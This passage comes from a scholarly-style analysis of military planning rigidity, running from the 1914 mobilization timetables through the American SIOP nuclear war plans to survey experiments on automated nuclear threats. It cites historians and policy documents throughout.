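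The belief in attack was real, but less naive than this suggests. Stein describes a General Staff that studied recent wars closely and expected terrible destruction. Moltke thought the war would probably be long. German generals wanted a rapid offensive partly because they thought Germany would lose a long war of attrition. A better understanding of trenches and machine guns would not have removed that fear, but it might have persuaded them that three armies could hold off France.

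### The argument that governments chose war

Marc Trachtenberg argues that blaming the timetables understates the responsibility of politicians, who knew what mobilization was likely to lead to and went ahead. The Russians tried to hide their preliminary measures, which he takes as a sign that they knew the measures were dangerous. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended using "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army got ready. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was already decided after the ministers met on 24 July. Trachtenberg thinks that goes too far, but he agrees that the decisions taken on 24 and 25 July greatly raised the stakes.

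The secrecy is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an army that wants a head start will hide its preparations whether or not it expects them to cause a war. Germany's open warnings are better evidence. After 29 July, nobody in St Petersburg could claim to be surprised by a German response. But the Russians could not have known how quickly Germany would have to attack once it mobilized, because the Liège plan was secret even from the German chancellor. The leaders seem to have understood that mobilization would probably bring war, but not exactly how many days it left them.

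Trachtenberg accepts a good part of the timetable argument. When Bethmann learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization, he stopped assuming that the Russians were bluffing, and that night he pressed Austria to negotiate. Grey was also offering to get Austria satisfaction from Serbia. Russia's general mobilization on 30 July cut these efforts short. But Trachtenberg points out that the danger of war had produced these efforts. Without the earlier military measures, Bethmann would have had no reason to give way.

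Van Evera interprets the same news differently, and thinks that Germany apparently decided to attack after learning of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew about the general one. If so, even a partial mobilization, which the Russian generals had failed to prepare, would not have kept the peace. Both men may be partly right, since Trachtenberg describes Bethmann that night as torn between seeking a settlement and fighting before Germany's position got worse.

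The historian Holger Herwig argues that governments decided on war first and then turned to their plans. He calls the German plan, in a passage Draper quotes, a "high-risk operation born of hubris and bordering on recklessness", but he regards it as the way Germany carried out a decision its leaders had already made. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, supports him with archival evidence that German leaders consciously risked war in 1914 to improve their country's worsening position. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", meaning one fought early because it would be harder to win later.

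The distinction between deciding and planning is less clear than Herwig makes it. German generals wanted to fight soon partly because their plan was going out of date. Schlieffen had drawn it up in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled the Russian army. From about 1910, Stein reports, German intelligence saw Russian mobilization getting faster, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have little prospect of winning. A state whose only plan will soon stop working has a motive to use it early, so the plan may have pushed Germany toward war years before mobilization began.

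Dale Copeland, whose argument Jervis summarises in the same forum, goes further than Herwig. Copeland ranks each government's preferred outcomes and concludes that Germany wanted a continental war more than a limited punishment of Serbia, because it might be the last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. France and Russia would have preferred peace or a negotiated settlement, and they mobilized only when they thought war was days away. Copeland therefore considers the long dispute over who mobilized first a distraction. If Germany was determined to fight, a better timetable would have changed how the war began but would not have prevented it.

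The events of the last few days fit his ranking imperfectly. A government that simply wanted a continental war would not have urged Austria to negotiate, as Germany did at three in the morning. Van Evera's more complicated ranking fits better. In his reading, German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia to peace, but preferred peace to a war that also included Britain, and they drew back when British neutrality began to look unlikely. But Trachtenberg notes that Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte both deny that Bethmann was thinking of a preventive war at all.

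### What could still have been changed

When the Kaiser made his request on 1 August, he wanted to fight one enemy instead of two, but the plan was an obstacle. The request is often described as a last attempt to save the peace, but he was not trying to avoid war, and Germany declared war on Russia that same evening. The episode is therefore good evidence that planning helped to spread the war westward, but not that it started the war.

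A ready-made eastern plan probably would not have kept the war small for long. The offer of French neutrality was a mistake, and French leaders were unwilling to stay out of the war. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, thought the worst possible outcome was for Germany to accept American mediation, because France would lose its chance of victory. If the German army had gone into Poland, France might well have attacked from the west within weeks. Even so, Germany would not have invaded Belgium, and the British government would have found it much harder to bring Britain into the war.

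The plans could physically have been changed. The Kaiser stopped the advance into Luxembourg with one message, and the Tsar held back a general mobilization for most of a day. Either man could have kept refusing, though this would have given the enemy a lead. Turning a million men around would have been much harder, but if Staabs was even roughly right, the trains could have carried them.

The lack of a prepared alternative better explains what happened on 1 August. The Kaiser had the authority to change the plan, he was in contact with his troops, and they obeyed him. He could order them to stop or to go ahead, but he had no other worked-out plan to give them. Later critics of the first American nuclear war plan complained of a similar lack of choice.

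Germany and Russia lacked alternative plans because of choices their leaders had made before the crisis. Moltke dropped the eastern deployment when there was no emergency, the Russian generals never prepared a partial mobilization, and the politicians in Berlin accepted the army's authority over operational plans. All of them could have decided otherwise in 1913 without risking a day's advantage. Once a crisis made the other options valuable, preparing them would have taken longer than the crisis lasted.

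Earlier crises make it harder to blame the timetables alone. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, Austria and Russia faced each other with strengthened armies, under plans that also depended on railways and speed, yet the great powers stayed at peace. A change in political attitudes helps explain the different outcome in 1914, because Germany's leaders had grown more worried about Russia and Russia's had become less willing to abandon Serbia. But Germany had also dropped its eastern plan between the two crises, so the comparison doesn't rule out war plans as a partial cause.

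The case is less useful for judging whether a fixed plan can deter. Germany told nobody that mobilization would send its troops to Liège at once, so the Russians could not have been deterred by the deadline they triggered on 30 July.

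## How the American nuclear war plan became rigid and was loosened

The first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), gave almost every long-range American nuclear weapon a target and a time of arrival. Officers in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the first version, SIOP-62, in about four months in late 1960. It left a president in much the same position as the Kaiser in August 1914, with authority over the forces but only one worked-out plan to give them. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan". It took effect in April 1961, and for most of the next two decades presidents and their advisers tried to get a plan with smaller and more varied attacks.

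### Why the military wanted one plan

In the late 1950s the navy and the regional commanders acquired large numbers of nuclear weapons, and even fighter-bombers could now carry bombs in the megaton range. By March 1960 Strategic Air Command planned to strike only about half the targets in the war plans, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy. Other commanders planned to strike the rest, and several often chose the same target. This wasted weapons and risked sending one command's bombers into another's explosions. The commanders held conferences and set up coordination centres in England and Hawaii, but the conflicts continued.

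In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single nuclear war plan. As Burr reports in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004), he wanted nuclear operations "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", so that crews would need few messages once the war had begun. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, objected that this would give up the flexibility of several commanders carrying out their own strikes. He also suspected the air force of trying to take over the navy's new missile submarines. President Eisenhower heard the argument in August 1960 and sided with Twining. Eisenhower wanted the strikes "firmly laid on" and insisted that the first strike be simultaneous.

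### How the planners tied the strikes together

The planners started with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut the list to 3,729 installations. They grouped these into 1,060 aim points, since one weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations. They then assigned weapons in order of arrival, starting with missiles, then aircraft from bases near the Soviet Union, and finally bombers from the United States.

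The first weapons would hit air defences along the edge of enemy territory, opening corridors for the bombers behind them. A crew heading for a target deep inside Russia would therefore depend on earlier crews to destroy the radars and fighter bases on its route. Every bomber and missile also had a strike timing sheet to keep it from arriving just as another weapon exploded. In *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), Burr suggests that the SIOP was essentially a collection of these sheets.

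The timing was even more delicate because several weapons were often aimed at the same target. The planners had to achieve a 90 percent chance of severe damage to many targets. If a single weapon succeeds half the time, three give a chance of 87.5 percent and four give about 94 percent, so a planner would send four. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that a standard of 70 percent would halve the forces needed and one of 99 percent would double them. His figures fit the assumption that weapons succeed or fail independently, in which case each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate takes the same number of extra weapons. The planners' standards required three 80-kiloton bombs for a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one 22-kiloton bomb.

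With 15 minutes' warning, the United States could launch the alert force, 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours to prepare, it could launch 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons. The plan listed these launches and those of sizes in between as "options", but they differed only in how much of the force was ready, so a president would not really be choosing among them.

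The writer Fred Kaplan, who saw the navy's files before the government closed them again, found an estimate that the alert force would kill 175 million Russians and Chinese, and the full force 285 million. Both figures are probably too low, because the planners considered mainly blast and gave little weight to fire. Eisenhower told an aide that a report on the plan by his science adviser had frightened the devil out of him, but he was about to leave office and let the plan go ahead.

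### What a president could leave out

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, noticed on a chart that the attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. According to Kaplan, Shoup asked General Thomas Power, who ran both Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, whether the United States could spare China if China was not fighting. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese in somebody else's war was not a good plan.

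Kennedy heard the official version on 13 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, told him that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". The planners had provided for only one kind of omission. Kennedy could spare any or all of the Soviet Union's smaller allies, except for their air defences, which lay on the bombers' routes. He could spare those too if he told the commanders early enough for them to change their plans. He could also forbid attacks on a whole category of targets, such as cities, but nobody had designed the plan for that, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that carrying out only part of it would involve "certain grave risks".

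All these choices had to be made before launch. Once the president gave the order, the Joint Chiefs had no effective way to rework the plan quickly. Major William Smith, an air force officer on the White House staff, wrote *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) six days before the briefing to summarise a long memorandum by Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers. Smith's paper described SIOP-62 as "a rigid, all-purpose plan" that the forces would carry out as written whatever the circumstances. The plan's only flexibility came from leaving out planned strikes, and after the alert force had taken off, nobody could hold back selected parts of it. A president could recall all the bombers, but he could not recall those bound for cities and let those bound for airfields continue.

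If the alert force took off on a false alarm and was then recalled, Smith wrote, American striking power would be much weaker for at least three hours. The forces still on the ground would be poor substitutes, because the planners had assigned the most important targets to the alert force. An adversary might therefore gain by deliberately causing a false alarm, and a president would have a reason to hesitate before recalling the force.

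### The planners' case

The planners had serious reasons for building the plan this way. Leaving out one group of strikes could expose the crews who depended on them. Weapons held back on vulnerable bases might be destroyed before anyone could use them. The Joint Chiefs thought the response to an all-out Soviet attack had to be simple, because headquarters would be destroyed, communications would be failing, and too many options would confuse the survivors. If Washington was gone, commanders to whom Eisenhower had predelegated authority could carry out a single plan, but they might not know which of several to follow.

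The planners also doubted that the Soviets would recognise a limited attack. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many were close to cities. Millions would die from fallout even if no weapon was aimed at a city, so Soviet leaders might not believe an American message that the cities had been spared. Smith listed another military concern, that the Soviets would learn of any American flexibility and be less deterred.

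The concern about survival was probably the most persuasive in 1961. According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), Kennedy sent written questions about sparing cities, China or Eastern Europe, and Lemnitzer answered that forces unlikely to survive an attack limited how flexible the response could be. Whatever the president preferred, a bomber on an open runway had to take off or risk destruction.

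The argument about Soviet perceptions is weaker, because the difficulty came partly from the size of the plan. Kaysen proposed a much smaller attack on 88 aim points, which he believed were the bases from which the Soviets could strike the United States. Of these, 26 were staging bases that could be attacked later. Another 42 were close enough together for 21 bombers to hit two each, and the remaining 20 needed one bomber each. The first wave would therefore need 41 bombers, or 55 if the Soviets shot down a quarter of them. He estimated that fewer than a million Soviet citizens would be killed or injured. The plan was risky, since it called for a surprise first strike if fighting over Berlin got out of control, and it relied on bombers slipping in under Soviet radar. But Soviet leaders would have been more likely to recognise it as limited than they would an attack on 800 military targets.

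### McNamara's five options

McNamara wanted a plan that spared Soviet cities at first, to give the Soviets a reason to spare American ones. His new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October 1961, three months late. It divided the targets into three groups: nuclear forces, other military targets away from cities, and military targets in cities together with industry and government. The president could choose among five combinations of these, two for striking first when a Soviet attack seemed imminent and three for responding to an attack already under way. He could also spare China or any Soviet ally under every combination, which met Shoup's objection.

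Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how much work this took. The planners had committed 1,712 aircraft, and one aircraft could need a different target under each option. For every flight, they chose a target, studied the defences and worked out a route. If the aircraft seemed unlikely to get through, they started again with another. They sent the details on punched cards to the commands, which wrote the flight plans and sent them back. A computer then searched for conflicts in arrival times. The job took about eight months, and SIOP-63 came into force on 1 August 1962.

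The new plan allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action, by the historians' count. It also partly addressed the false alarm problem, because ground crews would prepare more aircraft to replace the alert bombers that had taken off. The country would be less exposed if the alarm proved false, which made it less risky for a president to change his mind.

In other ways the new plan changed less than its list of options suggests, and a government insider later described it as "five choices for massive retaliation". Under the guidance, planners had to favour the fifth option, retaliation against everything, when options competed for the same forces. Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would use the option to retaliate against nuclear forces alone, and planners assigned weapons to it last. The United States still had too few missiles to keep any in reserve.

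Strategic Air Command's historians thought the deeper problem was that a selective response required central control, which an attack would probably damage or destroy because the communications were vulnerable. The president would be able to choose among the options before Soviet weapons landed, but perhaps not afterwards. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, a former deputy head of the planning staff, preferred to trust each commander to do his best with what he had.

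Kennedy received a briefing on SIOP-63 on 14 September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the president's copy of the briefing book at the Pentagon, because it would take only a few minutes to deliver. In an emergency, those minutes would have come out of the 15 minutes' notice that warning radars might give of a missile attack. The Joint Chiefs called the changes in their guidance for the next year's plan "minor in nature", and the basic structure lasted until the mid-1970s.

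### Nixon's search for smaller attacks

Richard Nixon received his first SIOP briefing a week after becoming president in January 1969, and it appalled him. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) gives the size of the plan's five options in 1971.

| Option | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first at nuclear forces and high command | 3,200 | 1,700 |
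| Strike first at those and other military targets | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first at all targets, including cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate against military targets | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliate against all targets | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest option used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. The plan no longer included retaliation against nuclear forces alone, the option Lemnitzer had doubted. A president could still spare whole countries, and could also spare the command centres in Moscow and Beijing to leave someone there to negotiate with.

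Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for "smaller packages" that could signal resolve without starting an all-out war. The Joint Chiefs resisted, as Burr recounts in *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. They argued that if the United States hit a few missile bases, the Soviets might launch their remaining weapons before losing them too, which could destroy the American forces needed for the larger plan. Kissinger made little progress until 1972, when a Pentagon panel took up the idea, and a group from several agencies then developed it further.

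The *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, completed in June 1973, proposed four kinds of attack. Major options would be much like the existing ones. Selected options would be parts of the major ones that forces could carry out separately. Regional options would use weapons already near the fighting. Limited options would be ones that planners could write during a crisis, for situations nobody had foreseen. In a limited war, the United States would avoid striking the enemy's national command so that enemy leaders could see how small the attack was, restrain their own forces and negotiate. The United States would also keep some weapons in reserve.

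Nixon signed a directive based on the report, National Security Decision Memorandum 242, on 17 January 1974. The NSSM 169 Working Group had estimated that turning the policy into working plans would take 24 months, and the new plan, SIOP-5, took effect about two years later, in early 1976. But it still consisted mainly of large attacks. Kissinger had complained the year before that "the SIOP is still the same" and that the planners in Omaha had gained only some theoretical planning ability. Small options, which eventually ranged from 2 to 120 weapons, became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, roughly a decade after he first asked for them.

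### Whether limited options make nuclear war more likely

Some officials thought the limited options Kissinger wanted were dangerous. A White House study of January 1972 warned that a president with limited options might find them "more tempting" to use in a crisis. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, wrote in December 1973 that the proposed policy came close to treating the use of nuclear weapons as routine. He feared it would make leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. General John Meyer, who then led Strategic Air Command, doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited.

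The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, answered the critics in his annual report of March 1974, excerpted in *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2006). He argued that nobody would believe a threat to destroy Soviet cities in response to a small attack that killed few civilians, so an adversary might be tempted to try one. A president with only massive options would then have to choose between suicide and surrender. Smaller options, he wrote, "do not invite nuclear war; they discourage it," because they would remove that temptation.

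The disagreement is about both how many crises limited options would prevent and how many limited attacks would escalate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president with only massive options would use them in 1 out of 100 crises, and a president with limited options would use the limited ones in 4 out of 100. The limited options reduce the risk of all-out war only if fewer than a quarter of the limited attacks escalate. If the options also deter half of all crises, as Schlesinger might have hoped, they reduce the risk as long as fewer than half of the limited attacks escalate.

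Nobody could estimate those shares with any confidence. The NSSM 169 Working Group acknowledged that escalation might be impossible to control, and in an August 1974 report the CIA considered the Soviets unlikely to adopt limited intercontinental strikes. Kissinger believed the Soviets would look for excuses not to escalate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, he also worried that too small an attack might convince the enemy to keep going or reply in kind. The attack therefore had to be large enough to change the enemy's mind but small enough for him to recognise as limited while nuclear weapons were landing on his country.

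Schlesinger was probably right that a threat of a smaller strike was easier to believe. But keeping a war small also required that a president could follow events, talk to the enemy and give new orders after the first strike, and the critics had better evidence about whether that was possible.

### Plans without the means to change them

A Pentagon study that Kissinger requested in 1969 found that the United States was well able to carry out an attack planned in advance, but that its command centres were not capable or survivable enough for a limited nuclear war. The Pentagon's main command post and its alternate were both vulnerable, and the president's airborne post could do only part of the job.

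Eight years later, President Jimmy Carter asked how a limited nuclear war would work. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, replied in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine* that the United States had a doctrine but "only part of the capability to implement it". An order to retaliate would probably get through, but nobody had made comparable arrangements for the president and his advisers to survive and direct a war over days or weeks. The procedure for a limited attack was not very realistic, since the Soviets had said they preferred to target command and control at the start. Nixon's directive had also called for exercises so that leaders could practise their decisions, but these never took place, and Carter had only recently begun drills.

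Nixon's directive had changed what planners were supposed to prepare, but a president also needed working communications, a practised staff and weapons that did not have to be launched immediately. By 1977 the weapons were the smallest of these problems, because many American missiles were now in submarines or hardened silos. Lemnitzer's warning about forces that would be lost unless they were launched no longer applied to much of the arsenal. The greater danger was that the president would be dead or out of contact when the plan needed changing.

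Changing the whole plan in peacetime was also slow. Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that writing new guidance and fully turning it into a new SIOP would take two years or more, although some limited changes could come sooner. Carter and Reagan both extended Nixon's policy in their own directives, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023).

Writing or altering an attack plan during a crisis, as the 1973 report had proposed for limited options, later became known as adaptive planning. Planners can produce a new option this way faster than by rewriting the whole war plan, but it still takes some time. The NSSM 169 Working Group expected this to go faster if planners reused pairs of weapons and targets from the big attack plans. The detailed plans can therefore help a president do something planners did not foresee if the crisis lasts days, but a president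 with ten minutes to decide can choose only from the options already prepared.

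## Does giving up control make a threat more believable?

Schlesinger tried to make American threats more believable by making the threatened attacks smaller. Schelling's driver instead gives up control by throwing away the steering wheel. States have hardly tested that method with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev talked of automatic rockets before the Soviet Union had built Perimeter, and Soviet leaders later kept Perimeter secret. The most direct evidence on automated nuclear threats therefore comes from three survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz. These experiments bear on an older argument about whether nuclear threats of any kind get states what they want.

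### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and other states more than 30 percent. A nuclear monopoly over the target did not help. States with that advantage succeeded only 16 percent of the time, as Perkovich (2017) notes in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book.

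Sechser and Fuhrmann think such threats are hard to believe because a country that carried one out would do itself great harm and gain little. Pakistan wants all of Kashmir but has lived without it for decades. If it threatened to destroy New Delhi unless India gave up the territory, India would have good reason to doubt that Pakistan would risk the backlash.

Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises. He found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, and he explained this by its willingness to take risks. A state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can risk going closer to one. He also criticized the other side's data, in which militarily weak states seemed to coerce better than strong ones. He took that result as a sign of faulty coding.

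Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that the side with more weapons had won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, no better than a coin flip. This understates his result, because their own table shows that the side with fewer weapons won only two and the other eight had no winner. Their better objection is that many of the victories were successes of deterrence. For example, Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American win, presumably because China did not attack Taiwan.

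Both data sets consist mostly of crises in which nobody made a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found that only six of the fifty compellent threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data included a nuclear threat. They count ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three plausibly worked: Truman's warning to Japan after Hiroshima, Kennedy's demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. That success rate is about the same as for states without nuclear weapons, but with only ten cases, reclassifying one would change it by ten percentage points.

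In none of the ten cases did a leader hand the launch decision to a machine. The nearest parallel came in October 1969, when Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle. Officials designed the alert so that the American public would not notice it, which made it too limited to look serious, and nobody clearly connected it to a demand. The Soviets had to guess its purpose. An automated threat would at least need to be public and specify the act that would trigger it.

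Downes and Glaser also explain why counting successes can mislead. Leaders who know what weapons a rival has and don't care enough to face them tend to give way before a crisis begins. Those who remain are about as determined as the rival, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win. Fanlo and Sukin make a related argument in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*. They find that a larger arsenal is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. The debate over superiority continues, most recently in the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026).

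The same selection effect would hide much of the influence of an automated launch system. If everyone knew that Russia had one, its rivals would stay out of disputes they cared little about and enter only those where they were prepared to defy it. The threat might then fail in most of the crises historians could count, even though it had prevented others. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), the published version of their study, Downes and Glaser expect nuclear capabilities to matter more when a threat comes as a surprise, because the target has had no chance to stay out. Announcing an automated system in the middle of a war would create roughly this kind of surprise.

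### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine such an announcement. In their scenario it is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended five years ago, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

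Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that the response would be "completely automated", with a computer rather than Putin making the final decision. In this version, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

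Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and whether Britain should help cross it. They also asked about the risk that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They ran the experiment three times. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from those to the ordinary one.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
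|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the public | about 1,060 members of the public | 117 Members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Text says who makes the final decision | yes | no | no |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to cross the line | lower | lower, but not significantly | about 9 points lower |
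| Perceived risk of an accident | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In Study 1, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the ordinary one. But support for crossing it differed by only about five points, ranging from 42 to 47 percent. Some of the additional strong opponents would probably have been undecided or less strongly opposed if they had read the ordinary threat.

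The accident result is awkward for the idea that automation makes a threat work better. As with any deterrent threat, obeying has to be safer than defying. Let *q* be the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crosses the line, *h* the chance if it holds back, *N* the harm from an attack and *V* the value of defending Estonia. Crossing the line is then worthwhile if

*V* > (*q* − *h*)*N*.

In Study 1, automation raised the public's estimate of *q* by 12.3 points and its estimate of *h* by over 13 points. If the two questions are comparable, the difference between the estimates did not grow, and a respondent who simply weighed the risks had no more reason to give in than before.

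Yet opposition did harden. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself lead a target to back down, much as in Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. That works if giving in ends the risk. Some respondents may have assumed that Putin would switch the system off once NATO stood aside, although the threat included no such promise. Others may just have recoiled from a situation that sounded out of control.

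Automation did not make respondents see Russia as significantly more threatening in general, or make them more supportive of military spending or keeping British nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three effects, which would have been disadvantages for Russia. They point out that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed such views close to their maximum.

### Why the politicians answered differently

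The MPs' answers are more relevant, because politicians would make the decision, but they are also harder to interpret. The MPs thought nuclear use equally likely under both threats but were less willing to defy the automated one. That nine-point difference amounts to about ten people in a sample of 117.

One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain. The comparison is strained because a 39 percent chance of nuclear attack is not small. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability would also treat an uncertain estimate of 39 percent the same as a firm one, so the explanation works only if the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself, as many people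 do.

They also suggest that an MP could defend backing down more easily by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. If so, automation may help a threat succeed by giving the target's leaders an excuse to back down, without making anyone believe the threat more.

The method may also have affected the result. Because so few MPs were available, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each one both threats, in random order. This gives more precise estimates from a small group, and earlier research suggests that it seldom distorts the results. Still, an MP who sees both versions can easily tell what has changed, whereas a prime minister would face only one.

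### What dropping one sentence can tell

In these experiments, a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision implied that people could not revise it. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence from Study 2 because a real system might well include an override, and they thought the original wording might have exaggerated the effect. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the ordinary threat. Study 3 used the same shortened texts.

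Without the sentence, the effect on willingness to back down pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant. Both surveys' estimates are uncertain and the true effects could be the same, so the difference in significance does not show that people yield to a machine only when they know that nobody can stop it.

The effect on belief also seems to have survived. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the perceived chance of a launch rose by over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 members of the public. That sample size matches Study 2. If the figure does come from Study 2, removing the sentence did not make the threat less credible.

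Neither comparison isolates the effect of the override. Respondents in Study 2 still read that the response would be completely automated, and nobody told them that Putin could cancel it. Many may have assumed that he couldn't. The two surveys also used different people, five months apart. These surveys are the nearest evidence on whether a threat loses force when its maker can still call it off, but Schwartz and Horowitz did not design them to answer that question.

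### How large the gain might be

Schwartz and Horowitz put their effects at 9 to 13 points and call them "meaningful but modest". These effects are probably near the upper end of what a government could expect, because the respondents had no reason to doubt that the system was on, whereas a target in a real crisis might. Suppose that people who think the machine is a bluff treat the threat like an ordinary one. If the target sees a 25 percent chance that the machine is real, the 12.3-point effect shrinks to about 3 points. At 50 percent, it shrinks to about 6.

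A leader can also get some of the benefit of publicly announcing automation by stating plainly what will happen, without automating anything. Schwartz and Horowitz found that a vaguer threat was less credible and less effective than either of the explicit ones.

Surveys leave out most of what happens in a crisis. A respondent reads a few paragraphs and answers alone, while a cabinet could consult allies, ask its intelligence services how the Russian system worked, and perhaps look for a way to disable it. It would also be under far more strain. These differences could make the effect larger or smaller. Public opinion would still matter, since Israeli legislators in an experiment that Schwartz and Horowitz cite were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

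The scenario also covers only one kind of threat, a nuclear threat that Putin makes to protect a conquest. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats are least believable when used this way, so automation has plenty of room to make them more believable. It could add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on a state's own cities, except where an attack might kill the leaders who would order the retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz leave this defensive use to later research.

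Studies of other automated weapons give mixed support to the idea that a threat becomes believable by being costly or hard to escape. *Cheap fights, credible threats*, which draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers, reports that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed, and that armed drones give states different ways to show resolve. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that states cannot send some important signals with machines. Troops stationed as a trip-wire make a threat believable because their deaths would be hard to ignore, and losing a drone would not provoke the same reaction. Nuclear threats also rarely deterred the language models that played national leaders in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

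A reasonable estimate is that a confirmed system protecting a conquest raises the public's belief in the threat by about a dozen points. Its effect on what people would do is smaller and less certain. For politicians, the best estimate of the gain in belief is close to zero. None of these figures can be used directly to weigh deterred attacks against false alarms, because that comparison requires the change in the yearly chance of an attack, not the change in the share of people who oppose a counter-attack.

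### An experiment that varies only the override

A better test would describe the same automated system to every respondent, with the same sensors, trigger and confirmation that it is on. One group would read that Putin can cancel the launch until the missile leaves, and another that nobody, including Putin, can cancel it once the system is on. A third group could read nothing about cancelling, as in Study 2, to show what people assume by default.

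*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an economics laboratory experiment in which participants set prices with the help of an algorithm that some could override and others had to follow. The hypothesis was that people would delegate more decisions to the algorithm if they could override it.

If leaders behave like that, an override would make the machine less certain to fire, but it would also make it easier to believe that a leader had dared to switch the machine on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO governments think Putin would carry out an ordinary threat 40 percent of the time. If they give a 20 percent chance that he has activated a system he cannot stop, which would fire 90 percent of the time, the overall chance of a launch is 50 percent. If they instead give a 60 percent chance that he has activated a system he can stop, which would fire 60 percent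 of the time, the overall chance is 52 percent, so the override would not have weakened the threat.

To detect this, researchers would have to rerun the experiment without the intelligence agencies' confirmation and ask respondents whether they believed the system was on. They should also ask how likely a nuclear attack is if NATO crosses the line and how likely it is if NATO holds back, using the same scale and period for both, because the threat depends on the difference between the two likelihoods.

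The groups would have to be large. If individual estimates of the chance of nuclear use vary by about 30 points around the average, a study needs roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 565 per group, and a 5-point difference in the share willing to cross the line takes nearly 1,600. There are only 650 MPs, so researchers would have to test most of this on the public, or on officials and officers from several countries.

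## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

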